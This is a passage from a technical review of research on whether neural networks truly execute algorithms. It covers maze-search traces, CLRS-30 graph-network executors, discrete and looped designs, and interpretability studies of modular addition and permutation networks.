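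In systems of several linked sequences, the steps can be written in many orders that compute each value before it is needed, but some of these orders were still much harder to learn than others. The same could be true of Buchberger's algorithm. It leaves open which pair to process next, so two correct runs on the same system could differ greatly in how hard they are to learn.

### Correct answers after invalid steps

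An experiment on mazes gave almost the opposite result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The scratchpad held a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues from the one with the smallest sum of distance travelled from the start and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of the trace records the algorithm adding a cell to the list or finishing with it, so a program can replay the trace and find any illegal step.

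One network trained on paths alone and another on correct traces followed by paths. A third trained on "swapped" data, which paired each maze and its correct path with the trace of a different maze. Each network trained on 500,000 problems. The table shows the percentage of valid paths.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | Tree-like | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
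| Tree-like | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | Tree-like | – | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Across all test sets, networks trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones in nine of ten comparisons. Yet whenever they produced a correct path, the trace they wrote before it was invalid for that maze. So an increase like the one from 10% to 80% does not show that a network has learned to search.

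The networks trained on correct traces also sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid trace. This was rare on familiar tree-like mazes, where 97.7% of correct paths followed a valid trace. In another experiment, all the training traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the network found a valid path in only 16.2% of cases, and 51.8% of those paths followed a valid trace.

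The invalid traces are weaker evidence than they look. A trace of that length has about 850 lines, and a single illegal line makes it invalid. If errors were independent, an error rate of about one in 1,300 lines would produce the 51.8% figure. A tree-like maze also has only one route between two cells, so a search with a small error can still end on the right path.

The experiment with swapped traces is stronger evidence, because it shows that a network can gain as much from irrelevant steps as from correct ones. But a network trained on correct traces may still use the steps it writes, since the two networks may solve mazes in different ways. An experimenter could test this by editing one of its traces halfway through and checking whether the path changes. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would show whether the extra tokens alone are enough to produce the gain.

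Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces. A small share lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than the meaning of the steps. But consistency was not enough in the experiments on generation order, where both orders were perfectly consistent and one still failed. The results probably differ because a network can find a path without A*, for instance by ruling out many dead ends at once, but had no comparable way to avoid working through the chain in the sequences.

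Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, did not make the traces more valid. For the network trained on mazes with random walls, path accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For tree-like mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and the traces stayed about as valid as before.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) measures the gap between the share of correct answers and the share of outputs in which the steps are correct too. The gap starts near zero, grows as the network learns to answer, and closes late in training. On this view, a network that gives correct answers after wrong steps has not trained for long enough. That might explain why a network trained on correct traces produces invalid ones. It cannot explain why swapped traces help, and even a closed gap would show only that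 steps and answers agree.

### Training on one step at a time

A researcher can force a network to rely on the current step by hiding everything before it. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, did this with RecurrReason, a benchmark of four puzzles. The network receives the current state and the goal, outputs the next state, and then starts again from that output. The networks trained on complete shortest solutions to puzzles of size N from 1 to 7, and the harder test used sizes 8 to 10.

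| Puzzle | Best result, new puzzles of size 1–7 | Best result, size 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Block World (moving blocks between stacks) | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

The best results came from T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters that the researchers trained further on the puzzles. GPT-2, with twice as many parameters, solved at most a quarter of the Block World puzzles of familiar sizes and none of the larger ones. The few Checkers Jumping puzzles that were solved already started at the goal.

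Mannem and colleagues point out that a legal move in Block World depends only on the top of a stack and that its solutions are short, whereas the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk. Compounding errors would then ruin the long solutions. But this can't explain the failure on River Crossing, where the solutions for sizes 1 to 7 average fewer than four moves. The networks had apparently not learned River Crossing's rule about which passengers may be left together, which applies to the whole state at every move. Too little data may also have caused the failure on Tower of Hanoi, since sizes 1 to 7 provide only 42 puzzles, but the networks also failed on Checkers Jumping, which had 2,700.

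Training on complete, correct solutions is therefore not enough for generalisation, even when the network has to work one step at a time. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, 2026) achieved much better generalisation by choosing the steps more carefully. They designed MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to execute it. Each step either looks up a definition or value, or rewrites one expression. For example, IF(e₁, e₂, e₃) becomes e₂ if the condition e₁ is true.

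As in the other experiments, ordinary code handles part of the task. When the network finishes a piece of the calculation, a procedure called PENCIL deletes the intermediate text and keeps the result, so the network never has to read more than 4,096 tokens, however long the program runs.

The training programs were random and produced at most 128 lines of trace. The test used 252 programs written by people, for copying and flipping bits, adding and multiplying binary numbers of up to 10 bits, and checking and solving small logic problems. The longest ran for 7,552 lines. The network got every token right in all 224,708 steps. Long programs require such high accuracy because, with one error per thousand steps, the longest would finish correctly only about once in 2,000 attempts.

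This is the clearest success among the experiments with written steps, largely because of its design. The test programs are new and up to 60 times longer than those in training, but the individual steps are of familiar kinds and sizes. Xu and colleagues trained the network on about 500 billion tokens of random programs designed to cover every kind of step. Networks trained with thinner coverage made mistakes. One replaced a name with another when it had to copy 52 entries, more than it had ever copied in training. Another had never seen a function without arguments and made seven errors in a program that used one.

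The result comes from one training run. The network executed a program given in its input, so the result does not show that a network can infer an algorithm from solved problems. Someone could write Buchberger's algorithm in MicroPy, but the current set of polynomials would have to fit into the 4,096 tokens.

Steps can also serve as training targets without appearing in the text. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) attached small networks that predict the exact intermediate state from a transformer's internal activity, and added their errors to the loss. In the Folding task, a program folds a sheet of paper and punches holes in it, and the transformer must name the original cells that end up with holes. In GridShift, a program shifts the rows and columns of a grid. Training used programs with one to four operations, and the main test used programs with five to eight.

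Gokul and Meher trained networks with and without this state training, using either absolute or rotary position encodings. Absolute encodings give each position its own signal, while rotary encodings make attention depend on the distance between tokens. The table gives exact accuracy in percent.

| Test | Absolute | Absolute + state training | Rotary | Rotary + state training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
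| Folding, more operations | 2.1 | 2.6 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| GridShift, more operations | 9.3 | 6.3 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| Folding, larger sheet | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Folding, both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Almost all the improvement on longer programs comes from the rotary encoding. Without it, networks fail mostly because longer programs use untrained positions, which is a format problem. State training added about two points, but it may help larger networks more. In a separate series of shorter training runs, it added 8.2 points at 26 million parameters, with a gain in all five runs.

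In *ORION*, training on scrambled states and training on exact states gave similar results when the networks used the same position encoding. The abstract presents the exact form of the states as essential because networks trained on random or scrambled states did much worse than the full model. However, all those networks used absolute encodings, while the full model used rotary ones.

Gokul and Meher also tested whether the network uses the states it has learned to represent. Removing the internal directions that carried the state lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. They also edited the internal activity 200 times to match the state of a different program, and the network never gave that program's answer. They acknowledge that the editing method may have been inadequate, but neither test gave evidence that the answer depends on the trained states.

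## Neural algorithmic reasoning: networks supervised to execute known algorithms

Gokul and Meher trained a network's internal activity to match an algorithm's states, an idea from an older research programme. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes the programme's aim as building neural networks that can execute algorithms. Classical algorithms come with guarantees but accept only inputs in a fixed format. A network that ran such an algorithm internally might apply it to messier data. These networks also help researchers tell steps from shortcuts, because the designer chooses the reference algorithm and records its states, which researchers can then compare with the network's own.

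### One processor, many steps

Most of these systems use an encode-process-decode loop. The designer represents the problem as a graph, whose nodes might be the numbers in a list or the points on a map. At each step, an encoder turns the input and the algorithm's current state into a vector for each node. The processor, usually a graph neural network, updates each node's vector by combining messages from the node's neighbours, for instance by keeping the largest value in each entry. A decoder predicts the algorithm's next state from the updated vectors, and the loop repeats with the same weights. Unlike a standard transformer, such a network can take more steps on larger inputs.

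The loss adds the error on the final output to the error at every step on the hints, which are the recorded states. During testing, the network must continue from its own predicted hints, but it usually still receives the number of steps the reference algorithm took.

Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, illustrate hints with insertion sort, which moves one number at a time into its place among those already sorted:

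A network can be supervised to execute a known algorithm by training it to predict each intermediate state as well as the final output. For example, insertion sort takes the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 through these states: 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 → 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 → 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

Each number is a node with a pointer to the number before it. The hints are these pointers, the current number and the slot it goes into. The textbook algorithm finds the slot by moving left one position at a time, but the hints leave out this search because a graph network can compare a number with all the others in one step.

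Graph networks became the usual choice because of algorithmic alignment, the principle that a network learns an algorithm more easily when its own operations resemble the algorithm's steps. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, for example, finds shortest paths from a starting point by repeating the update

d(v) ← the minimum of d(u) + w(u, v) over all neighbours u,

where d is the best distance found so far and w is the length of an edge. A graph network that keeps the smallest message already has the loop over neighbours and the minimum. It only has to learn to send d(u) + w(u, v). Veličković and colleagues cite proofs that better-aligned networks need fewer training examples.

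Graph networks and transformers are mathematically similar. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) point out in *Mind The Gap* that a graph attention network restricts attention to pairs of nodes joined by an edge, while a transformer allows attention between every pair. But a transformer that reads a graph as text must first identify which tokens describe which node.

### CLRS-30 and its limits

The standard test is CLRS-30, which Veličković and colleagues built from 30 algorithms in the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Networks train on 1,000 runs with 16 items and are tested on runs with 64. In 2022, one message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly every task at 16 items but averaged 45% at 64. The best network averaged 51% at that size.

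The benchmark excludes algorithms that output numbers or need new memory as they run. Buchberger's algorithm is unsuitable on both counts because its output contains coefficients and its set of polynomials grows.

The best average scores across the thirty tasks are now above 97%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives a published average of 96.64% for *FloydNet* (2026), a network that keeps a vector for every pair of items, though ten of its thirty scores come from runs with hints. Mohsenvand's own network, a looped attention layer that also works on pairs, averaged 97.04% without hints when trained on each task separately, and 97.20% as a single network for all thirty.

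These averages are weak evidence about long computations. In the official Bellman–Ford test, the correct paths are at most four to seven edges long, even though the graphs have 64 nodes. On graphs of 256 nodes with much longer paths, one version of Mohsenvand's network scored only 77%.

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the same runs to text so language models can train on them. It defines reasoning as a robust procedure that need not be fully accurate, which is a looser standard than exact algebra requires. TransNAR, a 2024 design by Bounsi and colleagues, is a transformer that reads the text and also attends to the node vectors of a trained graph network, so its success is partly evidence about the graph network.

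### A sorted list by step four

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023) describes the prevailing hypothesis that learning to predict hints constrains a network's internal states and prevents overfitting. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined this hypothesis by training the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers.

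The output part of the loss fell quickly, while the hint part barely fell over 1,000 training steps. The network's accuracy on one representative hint was low throughout the 15 steps of a run.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also tested the final decoder, which normally reads the answer from the node vectors after the last step, on the vectors from earlier steps. Out of 64 lists, it produced the fully sorted list for 5 at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. The reference runs finished at step 14 for 5 lists and at step 15 for the other 59. About 4 of the 64 would be expected to finish at step 14, because insertion sort finishes one step early only if the last number is the largest.

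After four steps, insertion sort has put only the first five numbers in order. Yet for half the lists, the decoder could already order all 16 from the network's vectors. The decoder could have done much of this sorting itself, because each node also holds its own number and the decoder compares nodes in pairs. To find the number that comes before a given one, it only has to pick the largest of the smaller numbers. Saldyt and Kambhampati warn that a surprising amount of computation happens in the decoders of these networks. But the processor must have contributed something, because the same decoder succeeded on 5 lists at step 2 and 52 at step 10.

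A network could also follow insertion sort faithfully while storing the final order separately. The poor hint predictions make that unlikely here, but they might improve with longer training, since the published loss curves cover only a tenth of the 10,000 training steps that Veličković and colleagues used.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour "rush-to-output" and interpret it as a shortcut. A fast exact method could give the same result on the decoder test, since comparing every number with every other in parallel sorts lists of any length. Tests on longer lists can distinguish the two. All three graph networks that Veličković and colleagues tested scored below 16% on sorting 64 items, which suggests that such networks usually learn something tied to the training length.

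### The repair

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that follows the textbook version of insertion sort, which moves a number one position at a time. To insert the 3 in the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the algorithm swaps it with 6, then with 4, and stops because 2 is smaller.

In the new network, each position is a node connected only to its neighbours. Each node holds a number and one of six states that mark its role, such as the position of the moving number or the position to its left. After every step, the network converts each node's vector to a four-bit code for its state, so the vectors can't carry a half-finished answer into the next step. The numbers stay separate from these states. A bit on each connection records which of its two numbers is larger, and a learned gate controls whether they swap, so the network never has to learn to compare or copy numbers.

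Choosing which node to insert next requires information from further away. When 3 stops moving, the node that holds 7 must be inserted next, although nothing beside it has changed. A virtual node gathers information from the whole list and sends it to every position. Mylonas and Spyropoulos gave this virtual node its own training target, which records at every step whether the current insertion continues or ends.

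After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers and got every state correct. By a rough count, sorting a random list of 128 takes 4,200 steps, compared with 75 for a list of 16, so even a small error rate per step would have shown up.

When trained without the virtual node's target, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. It had the same architecture and still trained on the correct states and numbers at every step. The information about when an insertion ends was available, but the network did not learn to use it.

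Perfect results at length 128 do not guarantee success at every length, because the virtual node uses softmax attention over all the connections in the list. Mohsenvand explains that softmax at a fixed temperature puts less weight on the right candidate as the number of candidates grows.

### Limiting what passes between steps

Bohde, Liu and colleagues had already tried restricting what a network carries from one step to the next in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024). They observed that the hints in CLRS-30 contain the algorithm's whole state, so the next state depends only on the current one. Standard networks nevertheless carry their node vectors forward along with the hints. Their modified network, ForgetNet, doesn't carry these vectors forward. It beat the unmodified network on 23 of the 30 tasks, with a gain of 25 percentage points on insertion sort. This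 fits the early-decoding result, because a network without carried vectors has less room to store an answer in advance. ForgetNet did worse on some tasks, such as the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm, where inaccurate hints early in training gave the later steps bad inputs.

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) went further and restricted each node and edge to a finite set of states. Each node attends to exactly one neighbour, which avoids the softmax problem. Edge lengths and other numbers stay outside the states and only help the network choose between neighbours. The network can add, move or keep these numbers but does no other computation with them.

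Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network with hints on graphs of up to 16 nodes for six graph problems, including breadth-first and depth-first search. It made no errors, even on graphs of 1,600 nodes. At that size, an ordinary graph network got 98.5% of nodes right on breadth-first search but did not get any whole graph right. Because the discrete network has finitely many states and each node receives one message, the researchers could also check every possible transition. That check proved that the trained network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size, which testing a sample of inputs could not do.

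Without such restrictions, a network can learn every training hint and still fail on unseen inputs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting node one edge at a time. The hint is the set of nodes reached so far. Six of their 23 trained networks reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected. After some correct steps, these networks marked nodes as reached before the search would have reached them.

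The number of neighbours each node has, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need, triggered the failure. As the researchers raised this input in one network, the failure came sooner, after 48, 16, 4 and then 2 steps. Holding it at a typical value removed the failure in all six networks, and resetting the carried vectors every four steps repaired five of the six. These interventions are good evidence that the vectors drift until they produce a wrong answer. The training hints couldn't expose this drift because 99% of the training graphs were at most five edges deep.

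### Training without hints

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained graph attention networks on CLRS-30 with and without hints. The table gives average accuracy on larger graphs.

| Algorithm | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The table shows that high accuracy on these tasks doesn't require hints. It doesn't show that hints do harm, because the averages with hints include some runs with different settings, and those runs lowered the first two averages.

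To measure faithfulness, Saldyt and Kambhampati wrote breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford directly into the weights of the same kind of network, a technique called neural compilation, and compared trained networks with these exact executors. The trained networks' attention resembled the compiled version only in the early steps, and even networks trained on hints predicted those hints well only at the start of a run. Accuracy and faithfulness were not strongly related. However, this comparison would also count a different correct procedure as unfaithful. When the researchers trained the compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to just over 80%, so training can move a network away from correct weights.

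They suggest that training works best for algorithms that can do many operations in parallel. Breadth-first search can process all neighbours at once, while depth-first search follows one path at a time. Run length does not explain the gap in the table, because breadth-first search still reached 92.9% with hints that visited one neighbour at a time, and depth-first search still reached only 11.7% with simpler hints. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network executed depth-first search perfectly, so the difficulty also depends on the architecture.

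Discrete networks are harder to train without hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained them this way on breadth-first search and never got perfect accuracy, even on validation data. Their best networks used k states to number the layers around the starting node, and most of their correct answers were for nodes within distance k. This method is nearly exact on shallow graphs but fails on deeper ones.

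Mohsenvand succeeded with a different discrete design, trained on answers alone. One version of the looped layer carries forward only the results of comparisons, such as whether one count is larger than another. In 12 CLRS-30 tasks, the input numbers affect the answer only through comparisons. On nine of these tasks, this version answered every test input correctly in every training run. Mohsenvand also replaced the input numbers in ways that should not change the answer. None of this version's 5.3 million answers changed, whereas a version that converts numbers to vectors changed up to 636 of its 2,048 answers on Bellman–Ford.

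Mohsenvand also trained the layer to decide whether 2-SAT problems, a simple kind of logic puzzle, have a solution, again using answers alone. An unsolvable puzzle contains a chain of implications that leads to a contradiction. When training allowed few loops, the network learned to join chains it had already found, which doubled its reach with every loop. After training on contradictions at most 16 steps deep, it handled ones more than 256 steps deep, with one error across three runs. In an earlier run with more loops available, the network learned a rule that worked only up to about 24 to 31 steps. That run also used a higher learning rate, so the number of loops may not be the only cause of the difference.

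### How much the designer supplied

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, obtained perfect generalisation from a universal transformer, a kind of looped transformer, with only 924 parameters for arithmetic modulo 10 and 280 for Boolean logic. In each round, the model counts brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions and replaces each with its value, stopping when no brackets remain. For example, in arithmetic modulo 10, ((2 + 3) * 4) becomes (5 * 4) and then 0.

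The researchers trained the model on expressions with one or two levels of nesting. It then solved every test problem with 3 to 30 levels, including arithmetic expressions of up to 18,085 tokens. The model learned the arithmetic task in all ten runs. Ordinary looped transformers that had also learned the one- and two-level problems solved at most 23% of arithmetic problems with three levels, even though the researchers gave them the number of rounds to run.

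Ito and colleagues built most of the algorithm into the design: the order of evaluation, the separation of one expression from another, and the stopping rule. The network had to learn which tokens open and close brackets, how to bring operands and operators together, and what each operation returns. Addition and multiplication modulo 10 have only 110 cases between them, since the order of the operands doesn't matter. Once the network has learned these parts exactly, the design guarantees correct answers at any depth. The test at 30 levels therefore confirms the design more than it measures what the network learned.

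Graph networks can have a similar advantage. For Bellman–Ford, message passing already supplies the loop over neighbours. According to Mylonas and Spyropoulos, Nerem and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which a carefully trained graph network recovers the algorithm and extrapolates to graphs outside its training distribution.

| Network | Training targets | Supplied by the designer | Left to training |
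|---|---|---|---|
| CLRS baseline | Answers and hints | Graph format, number of steps | The whole update rule |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | States, numbers and the end of each insertion | Links between neighbours, comparisons, six states | When to swap and how roles change |
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | Answers and hints | Finite states, comparisons, operations on numbers, number of steps | Which state comes next and which operation to use |
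| Mohsenvand, comparisons only | Answers | Comparisons and, for some graph tasks, the addition of path lengths | Which items to count and how to use the results |
| Ito and colleagues | Answers | Order of evaluation, stopping rule | Role of each token, table of results |

A discrete executor for Buchberger's algorithm would need at least as much design. The seven possible coefficients in F₇ could be states. Exponents have no upper limit, so they would have to be kept separate from the states, with built-in operations to compare, add and subtract them. The network would need memory for the polynomials it creates, and its hints would have to follow one order of processing the pairs. Some decisions, such as when to end a reduction or the entire run, would depend on the full set of polynomials. The insertion-sort network needed a separate target to learn a much simpler signal of this kind, so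 a Buchberger executor would probably need such targets too.

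## Evidence from inside the network

The states of a discrete executor are easy to read because the designer chose what each one means. In an ordinary transformer, the intermediate results are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and researchers have to work out what they encode. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as a coefficient, from this internal activity. In an ablation, researchers remove part of the activity, for instance by setting a neuron to its average value, and measure how much worse the network performs. In a causal intervention, they often replace part of the activity with activity from a different problem.

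### Why finding a quantity is not enough

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network gets its answer. For the family x² + ay, bxy + c, the first S-polynomial is ay² − (c/b)x. A probe for the coefficient of y² would probably succeed even on an untrained network, because a is already in the input. The coefficient of x is a better target because computing it requires division. But if c = 1 in every problem used to train the probe, the probe will also succeed on a network that stores only 1/b.

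A network can also hold a quantity without using it, as Gokul and Meher's ablations of trained states suggested.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a network computes a primitive. The quantity the primitive computes must be present in the network, and changing it must change the answer to whatever the algorithm would produce from the changed value. Both must also hold on inputs drawn from a different distribution than those used to find the mechanism. A change to the specific answer the algorithm predicts is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy, since damage to almost any part of a network lowers accuracy. For example, Todd and colleagues predicted which element the network would output when they intervened on cancellation in finite groups.

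### Addition as rotation

The best-known mechanism of this kind was found in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 rounds of training before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed rise grokking.

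The network places each number n on a circle, at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Its embedding of n contains the cosine and sine of this angle. The later layers then combine the embeddings of a and b using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

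Modulo 7, with k = 1, 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434, and 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975 for their sum. These are the cosine and sine of 2, which is 4 + 5 modulo 7. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
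| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one value of k and by 1.60 with two. The network works modulo 113, where a single value would give the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015, so it needs several. It uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with the values predicted by simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. When they removed the ten directions that represent the cosines and sines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The account held on the 70% of pairs missing from training, which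 are the only unseen inputs in this task.

The frequencies also became useful to the network thousands of training rounds before its test accuracy rose. During that time, someone looking only at its test scores could have concluded that it had only memorised its training pairs.

The textbook method is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The network's method has no step that corresponds to that subtraction, yet the network is correct on essentially every input. A researcher who had searched only for the textbook steps would have found none of them and might have concluded that the network used a shortcut.

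### Clocks and pizzas

Even for this small task, researchers disagree about what networks do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the clock. They found a different method, the pizza, in a transformer whose attention weights were fixed. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, whereas the pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in a direction that determines the sum, but it is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart. The score becomes

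|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pairs 1 + 1, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all equal 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for each pair, while the pizza gives 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. If two numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on a 12-hour clock face, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction.

Zhong and colleagues could therefore test which method each network used. Using modulus 59, they reduced each network's embeddings to a single circle. The supposed pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, while the supposed clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%. With three circles, the pizza network's accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that lie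 opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and disagreed. They found that the signals entering the neurons formed the same disc of midpoints in both networks, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Zhong and colleagues mostly measured outputs, so both sets of results could be right if the supposed clock network averages the points and corrects for their distance in a later step.

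McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the variants as approximate forms of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by except 1, but the network can use approximate sets instead. In the table above, the scores for k = 1 are positive for 1, 2 and 3, and those for k = 2 are positive for 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

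At this level of description, the clock and the pizza implement the same algorithm in different ways, much like two runs of Buchberger's algorithm that process different pairs.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as applying a single one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks that learn to combine permutations represent each one as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of 1 × 1 matrices.

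They argue that the neurons test simple facts about the result, such as whether it sends item 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when the first permutation sends item 1 to a place whose item the second then sends to place 5. A neuron can check this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible intermediate places. It subtracts the value for one permutation from the value for the other and gets zero if they match. The permutations that send item 1 to place 5 form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group. There are 25 facts of this kind, and together they identify the result.

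Stander and colleagues supported this with interventions on 128 networks. Swapping the embeddings of the two permutations reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one neuron input reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. Replacing the neurons' activation function with an absolute value, which should detect a nonzero total more cleanly, lowered the loss.

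These results are weaker evidence for the coset account than they appear. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Swapping the inputs, for instance, should harm the performance of any network that treats the two permutations differently, however it combines them.

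Wu and colleagues tested each explanation more strictly by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and bounds how far the real network can differ from it. If the bound is small enough, the program guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for all 100 networks they trained. With their own explanation, which combines cosets with matrices, it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the program took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

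For roughly half the networks, their explanation also guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks differed from the explanation in identifiable ways, although every network had the properties that the two earlier papers described. A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the bound may be too loose. But the successful proofs are stronger evidence than any of the interventions. They show that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together.

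Theorists have also begun to explain why training produces such features. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks that combine a sequence of group elements learn Fourier features one at a time, in order of importance.

### Multiplication after the written steps are gone

Multiplying whole numbers is closer to polynomial algebra, because each digit of the answer depends on several products, as each coefficient of a polynomial product does. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* compares two small transformers, each with two layers and four attention heads, on products of four-digit numbers. One was trained only on problems and answers, and got under 1% right. The other was trained with Deng and colleagues' method, which gradually removed the written steps, eight tokens per round of training. It got 100% right on new problems without writing any steps.

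Write the digits of the two numbers as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting with the units. The quantity that matters for digit k of the answer is the running sum

ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1.

The last digit of each running sum ĉₖ is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 36, ĉ₀ is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives 2 and carries 4. Then ĉ₁ is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, which gives 9 and carries 4. ĉ₂ is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so the answer is 1692.

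In the successful network, each first-layer attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores a weighted sum of their vectors at the current position. This sum identifies the pair but isn't their product, which the network could compute in a multilayer perceptron. The second layer later collects the stored results it needs. The third digit of the answer, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the products that affect the carry. Before the answer begins, the first layer has stored a₂ with b₀ at the position of b₀, and the other two pairs at the position of b₂.

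Probes read the running sum much more accurately from this network than from the failed one. Changing a single input digit also affected the right answer digits in the successful network, while the failed one missed many of the connections to the middle digits. These results are good evidence that the successful network represents the running sum and that its output depends on the right inputs. They do not meet the full standard for computing a primitive, because nobody edited a stored pair to see whether the answer changed to match, and the tests used only four-digit numbers.

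The successful network represents digits with waves, as the networks for modular addition do. Six wave terms explain 84% of the variation in its digit embeddings and 99% in its final layer. With ten digits, six such terms would explain about 56% of the variation even in random vectors, so these figures are less striking than they look.

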